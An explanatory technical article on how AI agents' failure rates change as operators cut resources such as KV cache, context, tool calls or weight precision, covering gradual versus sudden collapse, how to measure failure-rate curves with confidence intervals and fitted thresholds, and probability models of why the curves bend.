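# How AI agents fail as a resource budget is cut: gradual decline and sudden collapse

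## What it means for an agent to degrade gradually or collapse

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools and reads the results until a task ends. It has limited resources, such as memory on a graphics chip, room in the model's context, or the number of tool calls it may make. Operators, who run the agent and pay for it, cut these resources to save money or time, and at some point the agent begins to fail. In *gradual degradation*, also called graceful degradation, failures become a little more common with each cut. In *sharp collapse*, the agent keeps working about as well through many cuts, then fails at almost every task once the cuts pass a certain point.

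G and S are two invented agents that do the same work. The table gives the percentage of runs each one fails as its operator shrinks the cache that holds earlier text.

| Share of cache retained | G fails | S fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 2% |
| 80% | 12% | 2% |
| 60% | 27% | 3% |
| 50% | 36% | 3% |
| 40% | 47% | 4% |
| 30% | 60% | 62% |
| 20% | 74% | 88% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% |

An operator who can tolerate a 5% failure rate can cut the cache by 60% with S, but only by about 6% with G. Testing only the settings in the top and bottom rows would miss this difference and make the agents look interchangeable. S performs at least as well as G at every setting down to 40% of the cache, so "graceful" degradation does not always mean better performance.

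Cutting the cache further, from 40% to 30%, adds 13 points to G's failure rate and 58 to S's. The jump in S's failures can't be predicted from its results at larger cache sizes. A straight line through its failure rates at 100% and 50% predicts under 4% failures at a tenth of the cache, but the true rate is 90%. An operator using G can see how much each cut raises the failure rate and decide whether to accept it, while an operator using S has to know the cache size at which failures jump and how far the budget or workload might shift toward that point.

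### What an operator can cut

An *episode* is one complete run of an agent on one task, from the first instruction to termination. For example, an airline's support agent might receive a customer's request to move a flight, look up the booking, check the fare rules, change the flight and end the episode. A long episode can contain dozens of tool calls.

Without limits on an episode, agents can run up large bills. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a team that set no limits. Two of its four agents got stuck in a loop of clarification requests for eleven days, which cost $47,000. The paper proposes contracts that would cap an agent at, for example, 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), 50 calls to outside services, ten rounds and $5.

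A *budget*, written B, is the amount of one limited resource that the agent may use, per episode or per stored unit. The number is hard to interpret without its resource and unit. It also helps to check whether a percentage refers to the part removed or the part kept. Many papers report the part removed, in which case 90% compression leaves a *retained share* of 10%.

| Budget | What it limits | Can the agent notice a cut? |
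|---|---|---|
| KV cache (bytes per token) | The stored keys and values of earlier tokens, which the model reads each time it generates a new one | No; the loss leaves no mark in the text |
| Context and instructions (tokens) | The text that the model can read at once, including rules, tool descriptions and history | Partly; a summary may be recognizable as one, but its omissions are invisible |
| Stored memory (entries or bytes) | What the agent can keep outside its context and look up later | Only when a lookup comes back empty or wrong |
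| Weight precision (bits per weight) | The exactness of the model's own parameters | No |
| Output and thinking tokens (tokens) | The length of answers and of the reasoning before them | Only if someone states the limit |
| Steps and tool calls (count) | How often the agent can act | Only if someone states the limit |
| Error allowance (failed calls) | How many failed tool calls the environment tolerates before it ends the episode | It sees each failure, but the limit only if someone states it |

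The last column matters because an agent that knows it is running short can, in principle, change its plan. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) goes further and states that an agent can degrade gracefully only if it monitors its own consumption and adapts its policy.

An agent can fail completely even after noting its limit. In a coding contest from *R^3-Bench* (2026), the model DeepSeek-Chat had ten actions to share among six problems. It noted the limit at the start, then spent all ten actions on a single program for Problem C that never passed, and scored zero. Eight well-chosen actions would have solved four of the six problems.

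An agent may not always need information about a cut in its budget. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) compares the model Gemma-4-31B on telecom tasks at 16-bit and 4-bit weight precision. Failed tool calls rose from 1.45 to 3.64 per episode at the lower precision, but the final score stayed flat. The agent's recovery rate from failed calls was 55% at both precisions, and the environment had an error allowance of ten. The model cannot detect the lower precision of its own weights. It could only react to the failed calls, and that was mostly enough. However, the error allowance was a second budget, and the agent used more of it to make up for the lower precision, exhausting it in 46 of the 456 low-precision episodes.

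*Context compaction* replaces an agent's history with a shorter version so that the agent can continue within its context limit. The agent then has to rely on that version as its record of earlier work, and if the summary is plausible, this may be the hardest kind of cut to notice. Among the early failures in *CompAct-Bench* (2026), 56.7% showed premature commitment, such as treating an unresolved hypothesis as established, and 55.2% showed a loss of progress or task state.

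### The failure-rate curve

To draw curves like those for G and S, a tester needs a rule for when an episode has failed. A *severe error* is an error from a list that the tester fixes before the test, serious enough that one occurrence marks the whole episode as failed. The failure rate at budget B is then:

R_fail(B) = (episodes with one or more severe errors at budget B) ÷ (all episodes at budget B)

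Suppose 200 episodes run at one budget, and 14 of them contain one severe error each while three contain five each. The failure rate is 17 out of 200, or 8.5%, because each episode with a severe error counts once, even though there were 29 errors in all.

Chauhan, Krishna Kumar and colleagues (2026) state this measure explicitly for compressed agents in *Angle-Domain Attention and Rate–Distortion Retention for Memory Bounded LLM Inference*, which introduces Spherical KV, a method of shrinking the KV cache. They define the measure in an appendix and give their reason for plotting it: some methods "fail gracefully while others exhibit a sharp collapse" past a certain compression threshold. This reason should not count as evidence about the curve's shape. The paper's panel on failures against budget is an illustration, and its caption leaves the measured curves to a final version.

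The same appendix has a usable list of severe errors. It includes refusing requests the agent should have answered, answering requests it should have refused, making malformed or misordered tool calls, and producing structured output that breaks its required format. It also includes looping, abandoning the task, stopping too early and never stopping.

The list has to be broad because the kind of failure can change with the budget. *Control Under Compression* (2026), which shortens the instructions of tool-using agents, records 9,992 failed runs. Of these, 79.7% failed in tool execution and 20.0% failed because software could not parse the agent's output. Under the tightest budgets, two of the compression methods increasingly lost the format that wraps an action. Counting only bad tool calls would have missed about a fifth of the failures, and with those two methods the missed failures would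 have been concentrated at the tightest budgets, where a collapse is most likely.

R_fail(B) counts each episode as either a success or a failure, so a gradual curve describes the whole set of tasks, and each task may still collapse suddenly at its own budget. *Control Under Compression* hints at this. With one method at 50% retained, agents succeeded in 85.3% of runs where the budget met a calculated minimum length for the instructions, and in 31.6% where it fell short. If that minimum differs from task to task, pooling the tasks will make many sudden collapses look like a gradual decline.

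The pooled curve has a *threshold*, the budget at which failure reaches a stated level, and a *transition width*, the range of budgets over which most of the rise in failure happens. Linear interpolation between the points in the table above puts 50% failure at about 38% of the cache for G and 32% for S, so their thresholds are close. Their transition widths differ much more, with failure rising from 10% to 70% over about 61 percentage points of cache for G and 12 for S.

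### Where the terms come from

Engineers had words for partial failure long before language models existed. *Design characteristics of the 9020 system* (Blakeney, Cudney and Eickhorn, 1967) describes a computer that IBM designed for American air traffic control. A typical load required about 300,000 instructions per second and one processor delivered about 160,000, so a typical installation had three processors, two for the work and one spare. If a processor broke down, the spare took over within 30 seconds and no function suffered, which the engineers called "fail-safe" operation. When too few parts were working for that, the system went "fail-soft": it took longer over some functions, dropped some of the less critical ones, and kept running as long as at least one element of each major type still worked. As processors failed, service would therefore hold steady, then decline, then stop.

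A dictionary entry for the older term *fail-soft* uses the current term, graceful degradation, for the state of a system that keeps providing reduced service after a fault. Reliability engineers commonly contrasted such systems with all-or-nothing ones. The Bell Labs tutorial *Modeling the Effect of Reliability on Performance* contrasts systems that are always either fully operational or out of service with a two-processor computer, which can lose one processor and keep running at reduced capacity on the other.

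In psychology, Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow described a similar pattern in 1975, when they plotted performance on a mental task against the resources devoted to it. According to Smith (2003), in *Course Handout*, their idealized curve stays at zero until resources reach a minimum, jumps, and then climbs in stages until adding resources no longer helps.

The version closest to an agent's budget comes from AI research of the late 1980s, where the scarce resource was computing time. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) describes a robot that must classify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. Longer analysis makes a correct answer more likely, but the objects arrive at irregular intervals, so the time for each one varies. Dean and Boddy coined the term *anytime algorithm* for a procedure that returns an answer whenever it is stopped, and whose answers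 improve with time in a well-behaved way.

They compared procedures by their *performance profiles*, which plot the value of the result against computing time. In a "one-shot" profile, the result is worth nothing before some time τ and a fixed amount from then on, so the profile has a cliff at τ. In a profile with diminishing returns, value rises continuously and its slope never increases, so the earliest computing time adds the most value. This curve can also be nearly flat near the full budget, in which case an operator's first cuts reduce the value very little. A flat stretch there therefore doesn't show whether a cliff lies ahead.

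In Dean and Boddy's analysis, one-shot procedures perform well despite the cliff when the available time varies little and other events rarely compete for it. They are at a disadvantage when the available time varies a lot. By the same reasoning, S is a fine choice for an operator whose budget and workload stay constant.

A more exact definition of graceful degradation appears in Horvitz (2013), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, a paper that dates from 1987 despite its later posting. Horvitz divided the resource in hand by the resource that a complete solution needs and called the ratio the *resource fraction*. Graceful degradation is then a continuous decrease in the value of the result as that fraction shrinks. (A looser wording, in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (2021), asks only for relative insensitivity to small reductions.)

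Computers work in discrete steps, which makes true continuity hard to achieve, so Horvitz allowed for *bounded discontinuity*, in which a change of δ in the resource fraction may change the value by at most ε. The same test works on failure rates. With δ set at ten percentage points of cache, the table gives an ε of 16 points for G and 58 for S. "Gradual" and "sharp" are then two ends of a scale, and where to draw the line between them depends on how large a jump the operator can tolerate.

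Horvitz, whose work this section borrows from, criticized research on algorithms for treating a result as fully valuable if the program finished and worthless if it did not, when a partial answer is often worth having. R_fail(B) also allows only two values, since it counts each episode as either a failure or not. This is defensible for severe errors, because a wrong refund is still an error if the amount is halved, but the measure will miss any decline in quality that doesn't produce an error on the list.

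Ye and Tan liken a budgeted agent to a *contract algorithm*, which learns its budget before it starts and can plan how to spend it, whereas an anytime algorithm must be ready for interruption at any moment. The contract model is the better fit for an agent with a stated step limit, whether or not the agent plans around that limit. Neither model fits an agent whose cache shrinks without notice. It has no figure to plan around and no interruption to prompt a partial answer, so it continues with whatever remains in the cache.

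## How to measure the failure-rate curve

To estimate R_fail(B), a tester lists the severe errors, picks a set of budgets, runs the same tasks several times at each budget, and counts the failed episodes. The tester then adds an interval to each point to show how far chance alone could have moved it. A careless choice of budgets, tasks or score can make a gradual decline look like a sudden collapse, or the reverse.

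### Settling what counts as a failure

Testers have to list which failures count as severe before the runs, because a tester who has already seen failures jump at one budget can easily find some odd behavior that became common there and decide that it was severe.

Each entry also needs a test that two people would apply in the same way. In the list by Chauhan and colleagues, malformed tool calls are easy to test for because a program can detect them. Refusal errors are harder. Chauhan and colleagues define them by what the agent should have done, but in a later table they compare the agent with its uncompressed version. The two rules conflict whenever the uncompressed agent was wrong. For example, if compression makes an agent refuse a dangerous request that it used to answer, the refusal counts as a failure under the table's rule. The definition is the better rule for R_fail(B).

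Comparison with the uncompressed agent has its own measure, the *disagreement rate*:

Disagree(B) = (episodes whose sequence of actions and tool calls differs from the uncompressed run) ÷ (all episodes)

Comparing the tool calls of the compressed and uncompressed agents can reveal changes in behavior that leave the final result intact. However, two runs of the same agent can also differ, so some disagreement is expected even without compression. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Runs of the same agent often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Scores varied even at temperature 0, where the model should always pick its most probable next token, because rounding and the way a server batches requests can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied. Two runs can differ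 in wording and still make the same tool calls, so the disagreement rate between identical agents may be lower than these results suggest. A tester can measure that rate by running the uncompressed agent twice. If those two runs disagree in 60% of episodes, a 65% disagreement rate between the compressed and uncompressed agents is weak evidence that compression changed anything.

Chauhan and colleagues state in their main text that their method "degrades more smoothly than hard dropping", but they don't plot measured values of R_fail(B). Establishing this claim would require a measured curve for each method.

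### Choosing budgets, tasks and repeats

The first sweep should be wide, from the full budget down to one so small that almost every episode fails. Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, tested a small reasoning model on mathematics problems, doubling its allowance of thinking tokens from 256 up to 4,096 and adding a run with a ceiling of 10,000. They looked for the smallest budget at which accuracy was at least 95% of that in the 10,000-token run and stayed so at every larger budget. On two of their three problem sets this was 256, the lowest budget they tried, so the true value could be far lower. Their bootstrap interval could not show this, because bootstrapping recomputes a result on many random resamples of the data, and no resample can contain an untested budget. If a threshold falls at the edge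 of the sweep, the sweep should be extended past that edge.

The horizontal axis should show the budget the agent actually had. Chauhan and colleagues count all the memory the cache occupies per token, including page headers, pointer tables and fragmented space, because a nominal compression ratio leaves out these overheads.

The model, prompts, error allowance and other limits have to stay fixed during the sweep. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes for scientific tasks while also varying the model and the instructions. Extra time helped only when the agent had enough information, or a capable enough model, to use it. A failure-rate curve therefore applies only to the configuration tested, and a better prompt can change its shape.

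Using the same tasks at every budget makes the comparison more precise. A hard task tends to be hard at both 50% and 40% of the cache, so subtracting the results task by task removes much of the variation caused by difficulty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this pairing for comparing two models, and it works equally well for two budgets. If task scores at the two budgets vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

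One run per task gives an unreliable estimate of the failure rate. In the experiment by Wiedmann and colleagues, 42% of configurations had some runs in which the agent finished and others in which it didn't, and comparing configurations reliably took about five runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found that an agent's score on all 500 tasks could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of its ten runs they picked. An operator who measured each budget only once could mistake a difference of that size for the start of a decline.

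Repeats can't replace tasks, though. Miller splits the variance of an average score over n tasks, with K runs of each, into two parts:

Variance = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task ÷ K) ÷ n

More repeats shrink only the second part of the variance. In Miller's example, where the tasks' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, running each task twice cuts the total variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half, but more runs can never cut it by more than two-thirds. Doubling the number of tasks always halves the variance. A tester who can run 400 episodes at each budget will therefore estimate the pooled curve more precisely with 200 tasks run twice each than with 40 tasks run ten times each. The 40 tasks are better for seeing how individual tasks fail.

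### Putting an interval on each point

Suppose that 2 of 200 episodes at some budget contain a severe error. The measured failure rate is 1%. The textbook interval, which assumes that errors in the estimate follow a bell curve, runs from −0.4% to 2.4%, and a negative failure rate is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this. For a measured rate p in n episodes it is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence

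If an agent fails 2 of 200 trials at a given budget, its measured failure rate is 1%, but the 95% Wilson confidence interval extends from about 0.3% to 3.6%. An operator who can tolerate 2% failures can't yet tell from these trials whether the budget is acceptable.

The textbook confidence interval is at its worst when there are no failures, because its width shrinks to zero and implies certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of various sizes and found that these intervals were too narrow even with 100 questions, where a nominal 95% interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The choice matters most on the flat part of a failure-rate curve, where failures are few.

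An agent that completes 300 episodes without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. At that rate, the chance of no failures in 300 independent episodes is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, n episodes without a failure rule out rates above roughly 3/n at 95% confidence, so an operator who can accept only one failure in a thousand episodes needs about 3,000 episodes without a failure at each budget they want to check.

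Estimating a failure rate from random trials becomes impractical when failures are rare. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. They found falls far faster by training a failure predictor on earlier, weaker versions of the agent and testing the starting positions it rated as risky. They weighted the results to keep the estimated failure rate unbiased. A budget sweep also produces weaker versions of an agent, so the tasks that the agent fails at tight budgets could guide the search for rare failures at loose ones, provided that the failures have similar causes.

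These figures assume independent episodes, but runs of the same task are not independent. Suppose the 200 episodes came from 40 tasks with five runs each, and a third of the variance lies between tasks, as in Miller's evenly spread example. This share is the *intraclass correlation*, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses to quantify agents' inconsistency. The 200 episodes then carry as much information as 200 ÷ (1 + 4 × ⅓), or about 86, independent ones. Putting 86 into the Wilson formula widens the interval to roughly 0.2% to 6%. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping by passage tripled the standard error.

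Miller's usual remedy is a *clustered standard error*, which accounts for the correlation between results from the same group. Bowyer and colleagues found that this also gives misleading intervals when data are scarce, and they prefer a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group. Their objection matters more for a sweep with 40 tasks and two failures than for one with thousands of each. Bowyer and colleagues supply code for their intervals, and the Python library *evalci* (2026) does the clustered and paired calculations.

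### Fitting a threshold and a width

A logistic curve can summarize the whole transition in two numbers. The evaluation group METR fits one to agents' success on tasks of different lengths in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). With a budget in place of task length, the curve is:

R_fail(B) = 1 ÷ (1 + (B/B₅₀)^β)

B₅₀ is the budget at which half the episodes fail, and β is the steepness. Rearranging gives the budget for any other failure level f:

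B_f = B₅₀ × (1/f − 1)^(1/β)

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) uses a formula of the same form to convert its 50% time horizon into an 80% one. Applied to budgets, the formula gives the width of the transition. The budget at 10% failure is 81^(1/β) times the budget at 90% failure, which is 9 times when β is 2 and about 1.25 times when β is 20.

The logistic curve runs from 0% to 100% failures, but many agents never reach either extreme. For example, the invented agent S fails in 4% of runs with 40% of its cache and in 62% with 30%. A logistic curve through those two points has B₅₀ at about 31% of the cache and β near 13. It predicts almost no failures with 50% of the cache, where S fails in 3% of runs, and over 99% failures with 20%, where S fails in 88%. Adding a floor and a ceiling as parameters fixes this, but estimating each one requires data from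 a flat part of the curve.

If a collapse is so sharp that every episode fails below some budget and none fails above it, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimate of β grows without limit. *InteractiveWorld* (2026), which relates task length to success, uses Firth's version of logistic regression, whose small penalty keeps such estimates finite. Penalties also tend to flatten the curve, so a report on the curve's shape should state whether the fit used one. In March 2026, METR corrected its time-horizon model after finding that it had used penalized regression instead of plain maximum likelihood.

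A *change-point* fit draws one line through the points above some budget and another through the points below it, and puts the break where the two lines fit best. It suits a failure rate that stays flat and then jumps as the budget is cut. It will also find a best break in a smooth curve, so the tester has to check that the fit with a break predicts new episodes better than a curve without one.

The confidence interval for the threshold should come from resampling whole tasks, keeping each task's episodes at all budgets together, and refitting the curve to each resample. *InteractiveWorld* resamples tasks in this way, keeping the results of eight models on each task together. METR resamples families of related tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task.

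Extra budgets are best placed near the steep part of the curve, because the flat parts give little information about where the jump is. Under a logistic curve, an episode's information about B₅₀ is proportional to R(1 − R), where R is the failure rate at its budget. One episode at 50% failure gives about as much information as thirteen at 2%. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum critique of METR's time horizons, illustrates the danger of sparse data near the crossing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its fitted 50% horizon was 59 minutes because failing every two-to-four-hour task pulled the curve down.

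A sensible plan is to sweep the budget coarsely to find the jump, then run new episodes at several budgets around it. The flat part above the jump still needs a large sample if the operator intends to run the agent there, because of the 3/n rule.

### How a test can change the shape

Testing too few budgets can make a gradual decline look like a sudden collapse. The failure rate of the invented agent G climbs steadily as its cache shrinks, but a tester who tried only 100%, 80% and 20% of the cache would record failure rates of 2%, 12% and 74%, and might well report a collapse. Those results fit a straight line between 80% and 20% as well as they fit a sudden jump anywhere in that range. No sweep can show that a transition is narrower than the gap between two neighboring budgets, so for S the table supports only the claim that most of the jump lies between 40% and 30%.

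Averaging across tasks can make sudden collapses look like a gradual decline. Imagine ten tasks, each of which always succeeds above its own threshold and always fails below it, with thresholds at 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95% of the cache. Each task fails suddenly, but the pooled failure rate rises in ten even steps as the cache is cut. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proves a related result for curves of success against task length. The steepness of the averaged curve sets only a lower limit on the steepness within tasks, and many different patterns within tasks produce the same average. Data on task length can't show which pattern is right, because no task appears at two lengths. A budget sweep gives better evidence because it runs each task at every budget.

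Running each task several times at a budget in the middle of a gradual curve would help to show whether hidden cliffs in individual tasks are producing it. Bjarnason and colleagues' results at a single budget illustrate the method. The coding agent they tested solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run. If it always solved some tasks and never solved the others, 34.4% would also be the share solved at least once in five runs and the share solved all five times. If it had the same 34.4% chance on every task, those shares would be 88% and 0.5%. The actual shares were 52.9% and 15.5%, so the tasks differed a great deal, but the results on many of them also varied from run to run.

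An all-or-nothing score can make a gradual decline look more abrupt. Suppose an agent fills in a form with 20 fields, errors are independent, and one wrong field makes the whole form count as a failure. If the error rate per field rises from 0.5% to 2%, 5% and then 10% as the budget shrinks, the share of failed forms rises from 10% to 33%, 64% and then 88%.

Researchers have debated this effect in studies of how language models improve with size. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which seemed absent in smaller models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that much of the abruptness came from scores such as exact match, and that the same models improved smoothly when the score gave partial credit. Others have since reported abrupt gains even with continuous scores, so the choice of metric may not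 explain every case.

If one wrong field makes a form useless, a jump in R_fail(B) is a real loss for the operator, even if it appears only because the score is all-or-nothing. The dispute matters more for prediction. A tester who also records errors per field would see the error rate quadruple, from 0.5% to 2%, while two-thirds of the forms were still correct, and could anticipate the jump in failures.

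A mean score hides rare severe errors. Chauhan and colleagues compare only settings whose average quality is within 0.8 points of the uncompressed cache, whose averages lie between about 74 and 81. If a failed episode scores zero, a setting that ruins one extra episode in a hundred and leaves the rest unchanged loses about 0.8 points, so it could fall within that limit. They acknowledge the general problem and call for separate stability tests. Such an error can do far more harm than its small effect on the mean suggests, so R_fail(B) counts failed episodes instead of averaging quality.

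### Separating wrong answers from exhausted budgets

When the budget is a number of steps, calls, tokens or minutes, an episode can fail in two ways. The agent can finish in time and be wrong, or it can run out. Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable*, separate these for agents that answer questions by searching a memory of past conversations, with a budget of two searches:

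- p_wrong is the share of episodes that stay within the budget and give a wrong answer.
- p_exh is the share that go over the budget, whether or not the answer is right.

The failure rate is the share of episodes in which the agent goes over budget plus the share in which it gives a wrong answer within budget. Two of the memory systems tested each succeeded in under 3% of episodes, but one went over budget in 69% of episodes, while the other gave a wrong answer within budget in 93%.

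Counting unfinished runs separately from finished runs with poor results can suggest different repairs. Wiedmann and colleagues report how many runs finished and how many of those failed to beat a trivial answer by a set margin. On an RNA-folding task, agents left 38% of runs unfinished, and another 5% finished with a result that poor. On a galaxy-distance task, the figures were 24% and 41%. More time could plausibly fix many of the RNA failures, but most of the galaxy failures came from agents that submitted a poor answer with time left.

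Wrong answers can be split even more unevenly between finished and unfinished runs. On the hardest problems used by Oladri and colleagues, the model answered 81 of 200 incorrectly, and about 77 of those errors came from runs that hadn't finished by 10,000 tokens. The model was right in 96.5% of finished runs but only 11.5% of unfinished ones, so a tester who looked only at finished runs would have greatly overestimated its accuracy.

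Making the split requires logging why each episode ended and when its first severe error occurred. Some episodes belong in both groups. For example, an agent might issue a wrong refund on its third call and then loop until it hits the limit at the twentieth. The rule used by Shao and colleagues counts this episode as exhausted, but an operator who cares most about wrong refunds may prefer to classify by whichever failure came first. The choice doesn't affect R_fail(B) if running out of budget is on the list of severe errors, but it should be fixed beforehand, like the list itself. As the budget tightens, p_wrong can fall simply because fewer episodes reach an answer.

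### Projecting from old logs and rerunning

A tester who has complete logs can rescore them under a tighter limit without rerunning the agent. An episode that used nine calls counts as a failure under any limit below nine. Shao and colleagues apply their budgets this way, letting each agent finish and then counting its searches. The comparison of Gemma-4-31B at two weight precisions also includes a projected curve.

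A projection matches a real run only if the agent would have behaved identically up to the limit and then failed there. Real agents can often adapt. An agent told that it has two calls left may skip a check and answer sooner, and the software that runs the agent may ask for a final answer when the calls run out. In both cases the agent can succeed where the projection records a failure, but it can also rush and make a mistake it would otherwise have avoided.

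Data from Shao and colleagues allow a rough comparison between running an agent under a tight cap and estimating its failure rate from looser runs. In their original runs with the model Qwen3-8B, a low cap on steps kept every episode within two searches, and 38.48% failed, all by giving a wrong answer. They then reran every episode that had used exactly two searches, with a looser cap of six steps, replaced the originals with the reruns, and scored the full set against a budget of two searches. This time 9.55% gave a wrong answer within the budget and 37.65% went over it, for a total failure rate of 47.20%. Using the looser runs to estimate the capped agent's failure rate would therefore give a figure almost nine points too high. It would also put most of the failures down to exhausting the budget, although every failure under the low cap was a wrong answer given within it. The gap in the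 failure rate was under two points for the larger Qwen3-32B and negligible for Qwen3-235B. The comparison isn't exact, since the cap counted steps and the budget counted searches, but it shows that the size of the error depends on the agent.

Projection works only from a larger budget to a smaller one, because a log that stops at eight calls doesn't record what the agent would have done with a ninth. It doesn't work for cache size, instructions or weight precision, because cutting any of these can change the model's output from the first token. The compressed agent might never have produced the episode in the old log, so the tester has to run the agent again at every budget.

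## Why the curve bends: needs, redundancy, repeated steps and feedback

A failure-rate curve shows where an agent's failures rise, but not why. Its shape can come from differences in what tasks need, from spare copies of the same information, from small errors repeated over many steps, or from losses that cause further losses. A short probability calculation can model each of these causes, but every such calculation assumes that something is independent or constant, which may not be true in a real agent.

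### How much each task needs

Suppose that every task needs some fixed amount N of the resource, succeeds if the budget is at least N, and fails otherwise. The failure rate is then the share of tasks whose need exceeds the budget:

R_fail(B) = P(N > B)

On this reading, a tenth of the invented agent G's tasks need between 80% and 100% of the cache, while 58% of S's tasks need between 30% and 40%. The more similar the tasks' needs are, the more suddenly failure rises as the cache is cut, even if the average need is the same. If needs follow a bell curve centered on 40% of the cache with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, failure rises from 10% to 90% as the cache is cut by about 5 points. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the same rise takes a cut of about 51 points.

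Tasks have similar needs when each need is the sum of many independent parts. For example, if a task requires n pieces of text, and the standard deviation of a piece's length equals its mean, then the standard deviation of the total length is about 32% of its mean for tasks with 10 pieces, but only 3% for tasks with 1,000. Similar needs produce a cliff, but long tasks can still produce a slope if the lengths of their pieces aren't independent. In a codebase where every file is long, adding more pieces doesn't average out the difference between that codebase and one with short files. *KAIROS* (2026), which describes a system for serving agents, reports that the largest context an agent reached varied widely, with a long tail of very large ones. That makes a slope more likely, although an agent may not need everything in its context.

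Some tasks succeed even when the budget falls short. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, allow for this in models whose reasoning and final answer share a cap of b output tokens. They write L for the length that an output would reach without a cap, and F(b) for the share of questions with L at or below b. The *truncation rate*, 1 − F(b), is the share that hits the cap, which is the same quantity as P(N > B). The accuracy is then:

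Accuracy(b) = F(b) × α_c + (1 − F(b)) × α_t

Here α_c is the accuracy of the outputs that finish, and α_t is the *residual accuracy* of those that hit the cap. With a cap of 512 tokens on grade-school math problems, the model Qwen3-8B finished 37.4% of its outputs. It got 99.0% of the finished outputs and 31.8% of the truncated ones right. The formula gives an overall accuracy of 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%, so 43.1% of answers were wrong. If every truncated output had been wrong, 63% of answers would have been wrong.

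The measured accuracy was also 56.9%, but that match is no evidence for the theory because, as Nie and colleagues acknowledge, the formula is an accounting identity when all its inputs come from the same run. It makes a prediction only when the two accuracies measured at one budget are applied to another. On a set of reasoning puzzles, predicting the result at 2,048 tokens from accuracies measured at 512 was off by only 0.8 points, because the residual accuracy barely changed. On harder math problems, the residual accuracy rose from 17.8% at 1,024 tokens to 36.5% at 2,048, and the prediction missed by about 12 points.

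Residual accuracy often rises with the budget because an output that stops close to its end may already contain the answer. The scoring software can credit such an output because it takes the last number when it finds no marked answer. A budget cut can therefore raise the error rate in two ways, by truncating more outputs and by making each truncated output less likely to be right. On the grade-school problems, halving the cap to 256 tokens raised the truncation rate to 98.6% and lowered the residual accuracy to 16.8%. Together these gave an error rate of 82%, compared with the 67% it would have been if residual accuracy had been held at 31.8%.

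The needs model works even if tasks depend on each other, because P(N > B) is just the share of tasks whose need exceeds the budget. But it assumes that each need stays the same when the budget changes. An agent that knows its budget may shorten its work, which flattens the curve. An agent that keeps losing text may have to fetch it again, so its need grows as its budget shrinks and the curve becomes steeper than the original spread of needs would suggest. The need also depends on the language model. On the same math problems, the median output was 540 tokens for Qwen3-8B and 993 for Qwen3.5-9B, so an operator who switches models may move the threshold without changing the budget.

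### Spare copies

A curve can have a flat stretch and a steep edge even if every task is identical. Suppose a task needs ten facts, such as a booking reference and a fare class, and each fact appears in five places in the agent's history. A compressor deletes text at random, so that each copy survives with probability b, independently of the others. The agent fails if all five copies of any fact disappear:

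R_fail(b) = 1 − (1 − (1 − b)⁵)¹⁰

The table compares this with a history that holds one copy of each fact, and with one in which copies sometimes disappear together.

| Chance that a copy survives | One copy of each fact | Five independent copies | Five copies with a 20% chance of a shared fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | under 0.001% | 10% |
| 90% | 65% | 0.01% | 18% |
| 75% | 94% | 1% | 41% |
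| 50% | 99.9% | 27% | 74% |
| 25% | nearly 100% | 93% | 98% |

With five independent copies, deleting a quarter of the text makes only 1% of episodes fail. Deleting half makes 27% fail, and deleting three-quarters, 93%. Without spare copies, deleting just a twentieth of the text makes 40% of episodes fail. With random loss, unlike fixed needs, the same task can succeed on one run and fail on the next at the same budget.

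A better compressor can make the collapse even more sudden. If it deletes duplicates first, it can shrink the 50 copies to one copy of each fact, and the agent will never fail with 20% of the text. Removing one more copy then deletes a fact, so every episode fails. A sudden collapse at a very small budget can therefore mean that the compressor worked well, removing only duplicates until none were left.

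Useless text has a similar effect, because an operator can delete it without harm. Mason (2026), in *The Missing Memory Hierarchy*, estimates that 21.8% of the tokens in 857 sessions of a coding agent were waste, including definitions of tools that the agent never used. All the sessions came from one heavy user, so the share could easily differ elsewhere. If a compressor removes the waste first, the curve should stay flat at least until the waste is gone.

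The plateau depends heavily on the copies surviving independently. The last column of the table uses a *common-shock* model, which *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) applies to parallel answers from the same model. For each fact, there is a 20% chance that all five copies survive or disappear together, and otherwise each copy's survival is independent. When each copy has a 75% chance of surviving, this raises the failure rate from 1% to 41%. Even an unlimited number of copies would only lower it to 40%.

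Context compaction can easily remove all copies of a fact at once. A summary either mentions a fact or omits it, however many times the fact appeared in the history. Deleting the oldest half of a conversation also removes every copy in that half.

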